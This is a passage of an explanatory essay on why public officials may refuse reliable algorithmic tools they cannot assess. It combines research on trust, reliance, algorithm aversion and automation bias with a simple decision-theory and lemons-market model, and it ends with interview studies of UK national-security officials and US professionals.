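# Why Officials May Avoid Reliable Algorithmic Tools They Cannot Assess

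## Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

An algorithmic tool is software that predicts, scores, recommends or drafts something for a human decision, from a simple statistical risk score to a large language model. Public bodies already use such tools or are considering them. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) gives US examples, including the possible use of algorithms in bail decisions and Social Security Administration software that looks for anomalies in hearing decisions. Officials (anyone who decides or advises on behalf of a public body, from a caseworker or judge to a minister) can harm a government's work by trusting a bad tool or refusing a good one. Researchers have measured refusal less often than misplaced trust. One common explanation for refusal is that officials lack the skill to judge a tool's risks and limits.

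The head of a benefits office might have to decide whether her caseworkers should see a fraud-risk score, which estimates how likely each new claim is to be false. The supplier's forty-page test report gives an "area under the curve" of 0.81 and a table of error rates by age group. She came up through casework, and neither she nor anyone on her staff can tell whether those figures are good or whether the supplier got them from claims like the ones her office handles. Rejecting a score that works would leave the office paying false claims it could have caught, while approving one that doesn't would lead caseworkers to suspect honest people.

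### Trust, reliance and adoption

How this official feels about the score, what her staff would do with it, and how good it is are separate questions of trust, reliance and trustworthiness. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that later work still builds on, treat trust as an attitude. It is the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, meaning how far a person using a tool lets its output change the decision. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool or of the people behind it. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experiments in economics, gives its usual components as ability, benevolence and integrity. For a fraud score, ability matters most. From here on, a "reliable" tool is one that performs well enough for its stated use and whose main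 failures are known.

Officials' trust in a tool may not match how much they rely on it or how trustworthy it is. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. A caseworker may trust a score but never open it because doing so takes more time than it saves. Another may distrust the score but follow it anyway because two hundred claims are waiting. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the reasons for relying on a system that have little to do with trusting it. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) points out that people also sometimes see a trustworthy system as untrustworthy, and the reverse. So a questionnaire in which officials report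 low trust in AI is weak evidence of how they use it and no evidence of whether the tool deserved more trust.

Adoption is the choice to use a tool at all, and both organisations and individuals make it. The head of a benefits office decides whether the office will adopt a tool. If it does, each caseworker still decides whether to look at the score, and interviews published in 2025 dealt with this individual choice. Reliance arises only after someone has looked. Evidence about one stage does not carry over to another. For example, records of overrides, meaning human decisions that depart from a tool's recommendation, come only from agencies that adopted a tool, so they provide no evidence about agencies that never did.

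### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard vocabulary for the failures is older than modern AI and comes from cockpits and control rooms. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguished four things:

- Use is the voluntary switching on or off of automation by the people who operate it.
- Misuse is over-reliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions.
- Disuse is neglect or under-use.
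- Abuse is what designers and managers do when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people left working with it.

Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Abuse occurs at a different level of the organisation and can lead operators to both misuse and disuse. If a ministry imposed the fraud score on the benefits office without considering how many alerts a caseworker can check in a day, some caseworkers would accept the alerts without checking them and others would stop reading them.

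Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms. Designers often set the balance between false alarms and missed cases without considering how rare those cases are. Suppose one claim in a thousand is fraudulent, and a detector catches 95% of fraudulent claims while wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 claims, it will flag 95 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 4,995 honest ones, so fewer than two alerts in a hundred are right. A caseworker who stops opening the alerts is reacting to a real problem, but is also throwing away information, because a flagged claim is still almost nineteen times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random. Whether that information is worth using depends on what an investigation costs and how it affects honest claimants.

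This reaction is called the "cry wolf" effect. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, mentions one remedy that worked in earlier experiments, publicising how trustworthy the alarm was. This slightly supports the idea that people refuse tools because they lack information about them.

### What it takes for trust to fit the tool

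Lee and See define calibration as the match between how much a person trusts the automation and what the automation can do. Too much trust (overtrust) leads to misuse, and too little (distrust) leads to disuse. They also add two other properties, which may matter more for officials.

Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. An official who is mildly suspicious of both an excellent fraud score and a worthless one has poor resolution, even if mild suspicion is about right on average. Specificity can concern functions or time. Trust has high functional specificity when it attaches to particular parts of a system. A caseworker might, for example, trust the score on undeclared wages but not on undeclared partners, because the supplier had good data only on wages. Trust has high temporal specificity when it changes with conditions, for instance by falling after a change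 in benefit rules makes the old data a poor guide. "Calibrated trust" in the broad sense, trust that rises and falls with how reliable the tool is for the task, needs all of these properties.

The head of the benefits office lacks assessment skill, the ability to tell a reliable tool from an unreliable one for a given use. This differs from AI literacy, which is general knowledge of what AI systems do, how people build them and how they fail. Her trust therefore has poor resolution, meaning that it can be high or low but cannot follow the quality of what suppliers offer her.

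An official who cannot assess a tool need not refuse it. Lee and See group the grounds for trust under performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The official cannot judge performance or process from the supplier's report. But people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role, and Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance when full understanding is impractical. Officials routinely rely on structural surveys, drug approvals and actuarial tables that they cannot assess themselves. Anyone who claims that officials refuse algorithmic tools because they cannot assess them must also explain why they accept these other sources.

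### Two kinds of error

Once a tool is in use, its advice in a given case is correct or wrong, and the official follows it or doesn't.

| | The advice is correct | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The official follows it** | Appropriate | Over-reliance |
| **The official rejects it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of how people take advice from AI, reports that experiments usually use these definitions. Both errors are failures of calibration, in which the official's willingness to follow advice does not match the quality of the advice. The table alone gives no reason to think one error worse than the other, since the harm each does depends on the task.

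The table can be applied only in hindsight, since nobody in the benefits office knows at the time which column a claim belongs in. If a caseworker follows a tool that is right nineteen times in twenty and it turns out to be wrong, that is more bad luck than bad judgment, so only many cases can show whether the caseworker's reliance is well calibrated. Agreement with the tool is also weak evidence of reliance, because a caseworker who already thought a claim was honest before seeing a low score has not relied on the score. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies had people decide, see the advice, and then decide again. Researchers can then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong.

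In Raees and Papangelis's sample, 13 studies measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. This imbalance is a problem because an official can avoid over-reliance entirely by never following the tool.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to keep the two things apart. They define a person's reliance level γ as the probability of going with the AI when the two disagree:

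γ = Pr(final decision = AI's advice | AI's advice ≠ person's own judgment)

They then compare the person's score, B, with two benchmarks. R is the best score anyone could reach by choosing between the two opinions using all the information in each case. Rᵐ is the best score anyone could reach while following the AI as often as this person did. Reliance loss, R − Rᵐ, is the score lost by following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss, Rᵐ − B, is the score lost by following it in the wrong cases. They divide both losses by Δ, the difference between R and the score from the better of two fixed policies, always siding with the AI or always siding with the person.

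Suppose a caseworker and the fraud score disagree on 100 claims, the score is right on 70 of them, and the files contain enough to show which 70. Then R is 100, the better lazy policy (always following the score) gets 70, and Δ is 30. Real files seldom contain that much information, which would lower R.

| What the caseworker does | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice rejected | Right decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
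|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rejects the score | 0 | 70 | 30 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Always follows it | 30 | 0 | 70 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Follows it 70 times, at random | 21 | 21 | 58 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Follows it in the right 70 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The caseworker who always rejects the score never over-relies on it but performs worst of all. The one who follows it at random has exactly the right level of reliance but still performs worse than someone who always follows it. Neither caseworker has calibrated trust. A training course that only made people warier would therefore look successful in any study that counted only over-reliance. Guo and colleagues point to a related confusion in published experiments. Teams of a person and an AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people relied on it too little, but most of the errors that researchers counted came from accepting wrong advice.

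### Algorithm aversion and automation bias

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice when the evidence favours following it, or when one would accept the same advice from a person. The term caught on after experiments in which people avoided an algorithm once they had seen it make a mistake. Writers use it loosely, and Sunstein and Gaffe distinguish three situations that it covers. Preferring a person's judgement looks like a mistake when algorithms generally do better, may or may not be one when nobody knows which is better, and seems justified when people generally do better. The head of the benefits office is in the second situation, because she cannot tell which is better, even if a statistician could tell from the supplier's report.

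Automation bias means following an automated output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. Mosier and Skitka, who coined the phrase in 1996, described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting errors into omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came, and commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. It gives the example of the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. Those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was faulty.

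The same kind of person can show either aversion or bias. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment in which students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. They saw a computer's verdict before answering. They erred on 27% of the pictures that the computer got wrong and on 13% of those it got right, so they leaned towards misuse, relying on the computer too much. They did so whether the computer was accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. When the researchers showed the computer's verdict only after the students had answered, and later asked whose answers should count for a reward, the students leaned towards relying on the computer too little.

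### The claim in three links

The claim that officials avoid reliable tools because they cannot assess them needs separate evidence for three things: that the tools are reliable, that officials avoid them, and that the inability to assess them is the reason.

Testing the fraud score on claims like the office's own would show whether it is reliable, ideally by comparing its results with what caseworkers achieve without it. Records of behaviour, such as purchasing decisions, usage logs and overrides, would show whether officials reject it. Both kinds of evidence are needed, because an office that overrides a bad tool nine times in ten is acting correctly. Irlenbusch makes a similar point about calibration, which use and acceptance alone do not reveal.

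The reason for the rejection is by far the hardest thing to show, because many motives lead to the same behaviour. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, find three sources: people may not realise that they can choose between the automated and the manual option, they may misjudge the value of each, or they may knowingly pick the worse one. Only misjudging the options has much to do with assessment skill. Sunstein and Gaffe list more causes. Ignorance of why algorithms perform well is one, and others include the wish to stay in control, moral discomfort, belief in an expert's special knowledge, and a greater readiness to forgive people than machines. Irlenbusch adds that some resistance rests on principles such as dignity or agency, and no test result would answer it.

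The soldier-spotting experiments in which students answered before seeing the computer's answer show that people can refuse a tool even when they know it performs well. After 200 pictures, the researchers told some students how many errors they and the computer had each made. The students then chose whether their own answers or the computer's would determine their reward, which was 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten of the pictures. Among those who had learned that the computer was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own answers. The students were not officials and the stakes were trivial, but the result is evidence against expecting refusal to disappear once people can see how well a tool performs.

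There is evidence on the other side. Sunstein and Gaffe cite work on an algorithm that predicts which jokes a person will find funny better than the person's friends do. People became more willing to use it once they had a better idea of why it worked. But this does not show that they became better judges of algorithms, because an explanation might increase the use of a bad tool just as much. A convincing test would give officials of differing assessment skill both a reliable tool and an unreliable one. If officials avoid reliable tools because they cannot assess them, the more skilled officials should use the reliable tool more often than their colleagues do, and continue to refuse the unreliable one.

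## Why an official who cannot assess a tool may refuse it

The head of the benefits office cannot tell whether the supplier's fraud score works, and she may be right to turn it down. Whether she is right depends on how common reliable scores are, how much a reliable one would save and how much harm an unreliable one would do. A simple decision-theory model combines these three factors. It leaves out fear, pride and dislike of machines, so it shows how much refusal would result solely from officials being unable to assess the tool.

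### Deciding without a test

Suppose that every tool is either reliable or unreliable, and that the official believes a tool is reliable with probability p. A reliable tool brings a benefit B and an unreliable one a loss L, where zero means carrying on without the tool. The expected value of adopting is

pB − (1 − p)L

which is above zero only when

p > L / (B + L)

Suppose the benefit of a reliable tool, B, is 10 and the loss from an unreliable one, L, is 30. A loss three times the benefit is plausible for a fraud score, since a reliable one recovers some money while an unreliable one can stop the income of people who did nothing wrong. The threshold is then 30/40, or 0.75. If the official thinks that six tools in ten are reliable, adopting one has an expected value of 6 − 12 = −6. Because she cannot tell the tools apart, she should refuse them all. If her estimate is right, she turns away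 40 unreliable tools and 60 reliable ones out of every 100.

She does this even though she thinks each tool is probably reliable. In a survey, she would say that such tools generally work.

The same arithmetic may explain why the official relies on structural surveys that she cannot assess either. If she thinks a survey has a 0.99 chance of being sound, she should accept it even if the harm from a bad survey would be fifty times the benefit of a good one.

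### Adding a test

Now give the official some way of checking. It might be reading the supplier's report, putting questions to the supplier or asking a statistician down the corridor. Say that reliable tools pass her check at rate s and unreliable ones at rate f. Bayes's rule gives the probability that a tool is reliable once it has passed:

P(reliable | pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

A weak assessor might have s = 0.6 and f = 0.4. Out of 100 tools, 60 of them reliable, she passes 36 reliable tools and 16 unreliable ones. A tool that passes is therefore reliable with probability 36/52, or 0.69. That is still below 0.75, so she refuses every tool whether or not it passes, even though her judgement is better than chance.

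A skilled assessor with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 passes 54 good tools and 4 bad ones. A tool that passes has a 54/58, or 0.93, probability of being good, so she adopts all 58. They bring 540 in benefits and 120 in losses, an average net gain of 4.2 per tool considered. An official who never made a mistake would gain 6 per tool.

It helps to rewrite the condition for adopting after a pass as a condition on the check itself:

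s / f > (1 − p)L / pB

With these numbers the right-hand side is 2. The ratio s/f is 1.5 for the weak assessor and 9 for the skilled one. A training course that took the weak assessor to s = 0.65 and f = 0.35 would raise her ratio to about 1.9, which is still below 2, so she would still not adopt. At 0.7 and 0.3 she would start adopting, though for a gain of only 0.6 per tool. Anyone who judged such courses by adoption rates could therefore see no effect for a long time and then a sudden one.

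### When the official expects tools to be good

If the official instead believes that eight tools in ten are reliable, perhaps because a neighbouring office had a good experience, and the other numbers stay the same, the expected value of adopting a tool without checking it becomes 8 − 6 = 2. An official with no test then adopts every tool, including the bad ones. The table assumes that her belief about the share of good tools is correct.

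| Belief (p) | Check | Decision | Good tools refused, per 100 | Bad tools adopted, per 100 | Gain per tool considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | None | Refuses all | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Weak | Refuses all | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Skilled | Adopts those that pass | 6 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | None | Adopts all | 0 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | Weak | Adopts those that pass | 32 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | Skilled | Adopts those that pass | 8 | 2 | 6.6 |

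Lack of skill therefore predicts that an official will treat good and bad tools alike. Her prior belief, p, determines whether she refuses or accepts them all. The weak assessor acts on her own check only if p is between about 0.67 and 0.82, while the skilled one does so anywhere from 0.25 to 0.96.

So the claim that officials avoid reliable tools because they cannot assess them holds only if they also start out pessimistic or have a great deal to lose. The claim is also harder to test because the effect of skill depends on what officials believe at the start. Going from no check to a skilled one raises adoption from none to 58 tools in 100 among officials who believe p is 0.6, but lowers it from 100 to 74 among those who believe p is 0.8. A study that pooled the two groups might find little connection between skill and adoption even if skill mattered a great deal in both. A little skill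 can also make an official refuse more good tools than she would with none, as the weak assessor does at 0.8.

### The market for lemons

The model treats the share of good tools as fixed, but that share may change when buyers cannot judge quality. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) described this effect in the used-car market. Owners know whether a car is a "lemon" but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls.

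Akerlof's numerical example ends with no market. Cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. At a price of 1, however, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average car on offer is worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, owners whose cars are worth more than that to them withdraw too, and the average remaining car is worth only 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than it costs.

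The market for fraud scores could lose its careful suppliers in the same way. At p = 0.8, an office that cannot assess tools will pay at most 2 for one, because an average tool is worth 2 to it. If a reliable score costs a supplier 3 to build and test, while an unreliable one costs 1 to put together, the careful suppliers leave. The share of good tools then falls below 0.75, and the office that used to adopt every tool now refuses them all. The office is right to refuse, though its own way of buying helped create the situation. A skilled assessor would have paid up to 8.9 for a tool that passed her check. That is enough to keep careful suppliers in business, so one office's skill also benefits other offices.

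Akerlof adds that when buyers judge by the average, a seller who improves quality raises the reputation of the whole group and gets little of the benefit. A supplier that spent a year testing its fraud score on real claims would mostly improve the reputation of fraud scores in general.

The comparison is limited because Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, whereas a supplier that trained its score on another country's claims may not know how well it will work in this office. Akerlof also described several institutions that keep such markets from failing, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. If a guarantee made the supplier cover 20 of the 30 lost on an unreliable tool, the official's threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.5, and at p = 0.6 she would adopt the tool without checking it. Brand names help too, but they favour large suppliers, and Akerlof warned that such institutions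 can concentrate power.

Good suppliers can publish their results, but this only helps officials who can understand them. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard economic argument that if quality is verifiable and disclosure is free, nearly every seller will reveal it, since buyers will assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. In practice, the paper notes, sellers reveal selectively and bury unfavourable facts in complexity. Even when a supplier does disclose, officials may not be able to use the information. The supplier in the benefits office example provided forty pages that nobody there could interpret.

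### People choosing among good and bad systems

Erlei and colleagues then placed 330 participants in a small market for lemons. Each participant made 30 decisions about whether a photograph showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, the lemons, 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were lemons, and the researchers replaced all ten after every decision so that nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

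Some participants saw only the systems' names. If people working alone are right 55% of the time, as the researchers assumed, delegating blindly is worthwhile only when more than about 53% of the systems are good. The average participant should therefore have delegated everything when there were three lemons and nothing when there were six or nine. Others saw an accuracy rating, which was high for every good system and for one lemon in three. The two groups delegated at similar rates, and together they handed over about 60% of decisions with three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine. They adjusted much too little, using the systems too seldom when most were good and too often when most were bad. Participants who saw only names also overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of feedback barely corrected them. People who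 cannot assess tools seem to be less uniform than the model implies, and their starting beliefs may be wrong.

The accuracy rating led people to choose better systems when they delegated, but it did not make them delegate more. Their earnings rose clearly as long as no more than six in ten systems were lemons.

The result that least fits the claim about skill comes from 30 participants who faced nine lemons but had enough information to identify the one good system with certainty. They still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, and Erlei and colleagues estimate that they lost around 20% of what full delegation would have earned. Inability to assess the systems cannot explain why they did not delegate more. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish for control and lingering distrust, but did not test which was responsible. The participants were paid online volunteers risking pennies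 on unfamiliar tasks, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to its size in a benefits office. But like the soldier-spotting experiments, the result suggests that some refusal would remain even with perfect information.

### Reasonable refusal and warranted distrust

The official who refuses 60 good tools is not making a mistake by the standard of the decision model, because she does the best she can with what she knows. Philosophers and computer scientists who write about trust often apply a different standard, which is whether her attitude depends on what the tool is actually like.

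Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people trust a system to keep to some "contract", such as being accurate on claims of a certain kind. Trust is warranted if the system's ability to keep the contract causes it, and distrust is warranted if the system's inability to do so causes it. To check whether trust is warranted, they propose measuring how far people trust a system, making the system better or worse, and measuring again. If someone trusted a system because of its attractive screen design, making the system worse without changing the screen would not reduce their trust.

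The official with no test would fail this check at any value of p, because she makes the same decision whether the score is reliable or unreliable. With a skilled assessor, replacing a reliable score with an unreliable one cuts the chance of adoption from 90% to 10%. Applied to decisions, the definition makes the untested official's refusal unwarranted even for the 40 bad tools, and her acceptance at p = 0.8 unwarranted even for the 80 good ones. A refusal can therefore be both reasonable and unwarranted, and it then makes little sense to urge the official to be more trusting. She needs evidence that would differ between good and bad tools.

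In her 2009 lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill made a similar point about public life in general. She argued that the practical aim is to place and refuse trust intelligently, and that increasing trust is no use if it goes to the untrustworthy. She gave the examples of investors who wrongly trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents who wrongly mistrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles.

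O'Neill also shifts some of the responsibility away from the person who has to judge. Doctors ask patients to sign consent forms that are often incomprehensible. The doctors may well be trustworthy, but the forms give patients no usable way to tell. In the decision model, s and f depend as much on what the supplier gives the official to read as on her skill. A two-page account of how the score did on last year's claims from her own office might turn a weak assessor into an adequate one without any training. But information that is easy to read can rest on doubtful assumptions. O'Neill's example is school league tables, which are simple because they assume, for instance, that an exam mark means the same in every subject.

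Refusing a tool is also different from distrusting it. *Trust and Distrust*, D'Cruz's survey of the philosophical literature, stresses that someone who doesn't trust may simply be undecided. An undecided official who gets a better check will use it. But distrust tends to confirm itself, since a distrustful person reads even favourable evidence as misleading, and it spreads from one target to related ones. An official who distrusts the supplier may take an excellent test result as a sign that someone rigged the test. In the model, she would then learn nothing from a pass, however good the test was. D'Cruz is writing about distrust between people, so this fits the supplier better than the software.

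Some reasons for distrust would remain even if tests showed that a tool was reliable. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) imagine a health insurer that uses a certified system to predict customers' future illnesses and raise their premiums. The customers have reason to distrust the system even if every prediction is sound, because the insurer is using it against their interests. An official might similarly refuse an accurate fraud score because she expects the ministry to use it to cut off payments before anyone has looked at the file. It would be a mistake to count her among those who lack the skill to assess the score.

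### Trials, borrowed judgement and blame

Three assumptions affect the model's result: the official must adopt a tool completely or not at all, she has only her own check to rely on, and she weighs gains and losses as the public would.

If she can start small, refusing every tool is no longer her best option. Suppose she tries each score on a twentieth of claims, where a bad one loses 1.5 instead of 30, and the trial shows for certain whether it works. At p = 0.6, with no other check, she now gains 5.4 per tool considered, more than the skilled assessor who has to decide at once. But she must be able to interpret the trial's results and withdraw afterwards. If she reads trials no better than she reads reports, refusing every tool is again her best option. A trial of a fraud score will show how many flagged claims were fraudulent, but not how many fraudulent claims the score missed, unless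 someone also investigates claims it did not flag.

She might also rely on someone else's judgement, for example through accreditation. Jacovi and colleagues call this trust "by proxy" and point out that whether to trust the expert is then a question of trust between people. That is often easier to decide. Suppose a reviewer either is as good as the skilled assessor or passes every tool. At p = 0.6, the official should adopt a tool that passes if she is more than about 59% sure that the reviewer is skilled, whereas she would need to be 75% sure of the tool to adopt it without a review. She can also use what she learns about a reviewer when considering the next tool, as people do with surveyors and medicines regulators.

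Personal consequences discourage adoption. Suppose the official gets credit for a tenth of the benefit, or 1, but bears half of the loss, or 15, in the form of hearings, headlines and a stalled career. Her threshold for adoption is then 15/16, or about 94%. Even the skilled assessor is only 93% sure after a tool passes, so she too refuses every tool. An observer could not distinguish her from a colleague who cannot read the supplier's report, but training would not change her decision. Irlenbusch lists "defensive rejection" among the ways that accountability can distort reliance on AI, along with shifting blame onto the machine. Accountability can therefore also encourage adoption. If an inquiry would punish her for missing fraud but excuse her for following approved software, she has a reason to adopt scores that she doubts.

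These complications narrow the argument without refuting its core. Lack of skill leads officials to refuse all tools if they start out doubtful or have much to lose, and if they also have no easy way to try a tool and nobody whose judgement they trust. When officials bear most of the loss themselves, an observer can infer almost nothing about their skill from a refusal.

### The cost of slow adoption

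A refusal that makes sense for one office may still be bad for the government as a whole. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that slow adoption of AI by the US federal government is itself dangerous. The essay covers far more than risk scores and is mainly about large language models and their successors.

Vaintrob gives three reasons why slow government adoption of AI is risky. First, advanced AI will create problems that move too fast and are too technical for a government working at its present pace, such as how to check what AI companies are doing. Second, groups that adopt AI, whether companies or one well-equipped part of the state, will gain power over those that don't, and democratic oversight will weaken. Third, a government that delays may later adopt AI in a rush, after a crisis or a sudden change of priorities,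 with less time for testing and less bargaining power over suppliers.

In the decision model, a crisis can cause a rush to adopt tools that officials still cannot assess. Suppose the crisis makes carrying on without a tool much worse, so that the benefit of a reliable one rises from 10 to 30. The probability of reliability needed to justify adoption then falls from 0.75 to 0.5. At p = 0.6, an official with no test switches from refusing every tool to adopting every tool, including the 40 bad ones in each 100, even though she has learned nothing new about them. A government that had built up its ability to assess tools before the crisis would also adopt more of them, but it would use its assessments to choose which ones.

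Evidence that most of the government was slow to adopt AI does not show that it turned down tools that worked. Vaintrob reports that, as of early 2025, private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and public-sector professionals said they used AI less than most Americans did. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. But the number of AI uses that civilian agencies disclosed more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. The causes Vaintrob lists for the slow adoption include scarce technical talent, but also procurement rules, old computer systems, legal requirements, and staff who see little reward for taking a risk on something new.

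Critics reply that haste is also dangerous. A government that relies on a company's AI may hesitate to regulate that company, because any restriction would disrupt the government's own work. It may also become unable to switch suppliers. Some critics think the obstacle to good AI policy is a lack of will to regulate, not a lack of competence. Others question whether gradual adoption is safer than a late rush. The essay gives reasons to think it is, but no examples.

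Vaintrob concedes much of this, warning that AI in government could give outsiders a way to subvert it, weaken oversight of AI companies and encourage other countries to race, and that even steady adoption might dull officials' sense of the risks. Vaintrob also grants that poor judgement and short-sighted incentives would hamper a government however much AI it used. On dependence, Vaintrob answers that a government is more exposed to private influence if it lacks experienced staff and cannot compare products, and proposes separating the people who buy AI from those who regulate it. This is a fair answer to the worry about being unable to switch supplier, but it addresses the reluctance to regulate less well, since even a well-staffed agency would lose something if its main system had to be withdrawn.

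The essay favours measures that make adoption both easier and safer, such as hiring technical staff, funding the government's own testing and letting one agency reuse another's approval of a system. It rejects a general choice between speeding up and slowing down. In the model, technical staff raise s and lower f, so offices accept more good tools and reject more bad ones. Publicity that merely persuaded officials that AI works would raise p without changing s or f, and at some point offices that had been refusing every tool would start accepting every tool. Vaintrob similarly warns that loud campaigning for AI in government may lead agencies to buy tools that don't help.

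## What officials say about the tools they avoid

The decision model shows when an official who cannot assess a tool would do best to refuse it. Researchers have mostly studied whether officials actually refuse for that reason by asking them. In interviews, surveys and one staged exercise, some officials have said they hesitated because they lacked knowledge. They have also cited fear of blame, legal duties, poor data, procurement and faults in the tools.

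### National security officials in the UK

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines officials who make or advise on decisions such as whether to authorise military action. The intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government, commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mainly intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise on election security with 16 senior officials from several departments and agencies. Some of the intelligence in the exercise was presented as coming from a machine-learning classifier, software that sorts items into categories. The classifier did not exist,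 and the researchers had invented its outputs.

The senior officials scrutinised this intelligence much more closely than they normally would other sources. All were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted other sources, open or secret, to confirm the classifier's findings. A minority asked for technical details, such as the system's previous uses and training. Technical knowledge varied widely, and the better informed led the discussion while others were left out of parts of it. One participant, who admitted knowing very little about AI, said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

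That is a direct statement of the skills explanation. But officials at every level of expertise wanted strong assurance, meaning testing, documentation and review to justify relying on the model. If lack of skill were the main obstacle, the experts should have been more willing to act than everyone else. The exercise was a weak test of this, because the classifier was invented and had no real track record for experts to examine.

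The stakes may also explain why the experts held back. If acting on a false report would do nineteen times as much harm as acting on a true one would do good, the decision model's threshold for acting is 0.95 confidence, and few assessors could be that sure of a new system.

The officials would use the classifier to trigger an investigation or decide where to look next, but not as the only ground for high-stakes action. They had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than to work out causes. Lee and See call this kind of distinction functional specificity, and it suggests that people who cannot evaluate a model may still have sensible views about where it could be useful. Using the output as a lead also limits the damage if it is wrong, much like trying a fraud score on a few claims. However, Hughes and colleagues warn that checking AI outputs by hand could use up the time that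 the AI saves.

The study also helps explain why officials accept other evidence they cannot assess. Intelligence analysts attach standard confidence ratings to their judgements, and senior officials normally take those ratings at face value. One participant said that if a report "requires any skill and interpretation" from its reader, "it has gone wrong". These officials seldom need the skill to assess a report because they trust the process that produced it. AI systems had no equivalent process. At the time, the UK government had no agreed minimum technical standards for the AI systems it used. Hughes and colleagues recommended accrediting systems and briefing officials.

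Because the classifier was fictitious, no one can tell whether the officials trusted it too little. They also knew researchers were watching, which may have changed how they behaved. The findings describe early attitudes, and Hughes and colleagues expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became more familiar.

### Judging "a really good model"

For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 people in the United States between October 2023 and October 2024 to learn why people consult or ignore AI tools at work. Six worked in medicine, four in journalism, two in law and four in public health and welfare. Of those last four, two were practitioners and two were researchers who had worked closely with practitioners.

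A participant in medicine came closest to the skills explanation. They said that so many different people were now producing models, and clinicians had so little contact with modern machine learning, that some struggled to "judge what's a really good model". Yu and Talwalkar conclude that people in this position may choose tools because they are overconfident in what AI can do. But the participant also gave a reason for not using AI, which was that nobody was clear what the models added or whether they were safe. This fits the decision model, in which a lack of skill can lead people either to use a tool or to avoid it.

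A public health participant, whom the study lists as a beginner with AI, could still assess some of its output. The participant used AI to write spreadsheet formulas because a wrong formula doesn't work. Social media posts were harder, and the participant thought the AI's drafts were about as good as an intern's and not ready to publish. When asked to explain vaccines with an analogy, the model produced one about a football match for Latino audiences and one about a bulletproof vest for Black audiences. The participant immediately saw that the second was offensive, but found that the model had improved when they repeated the test later.

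In this case, officials could assess the tool because they knew the audience and had tried it more than once, and they needed little AI literacy. A fraud score is hard to check this way. A caseworker can recognize an offensive paragraph by reading it, but can't tell from a single number whether a claim is false.

### Blame, legal duties and professional judgement

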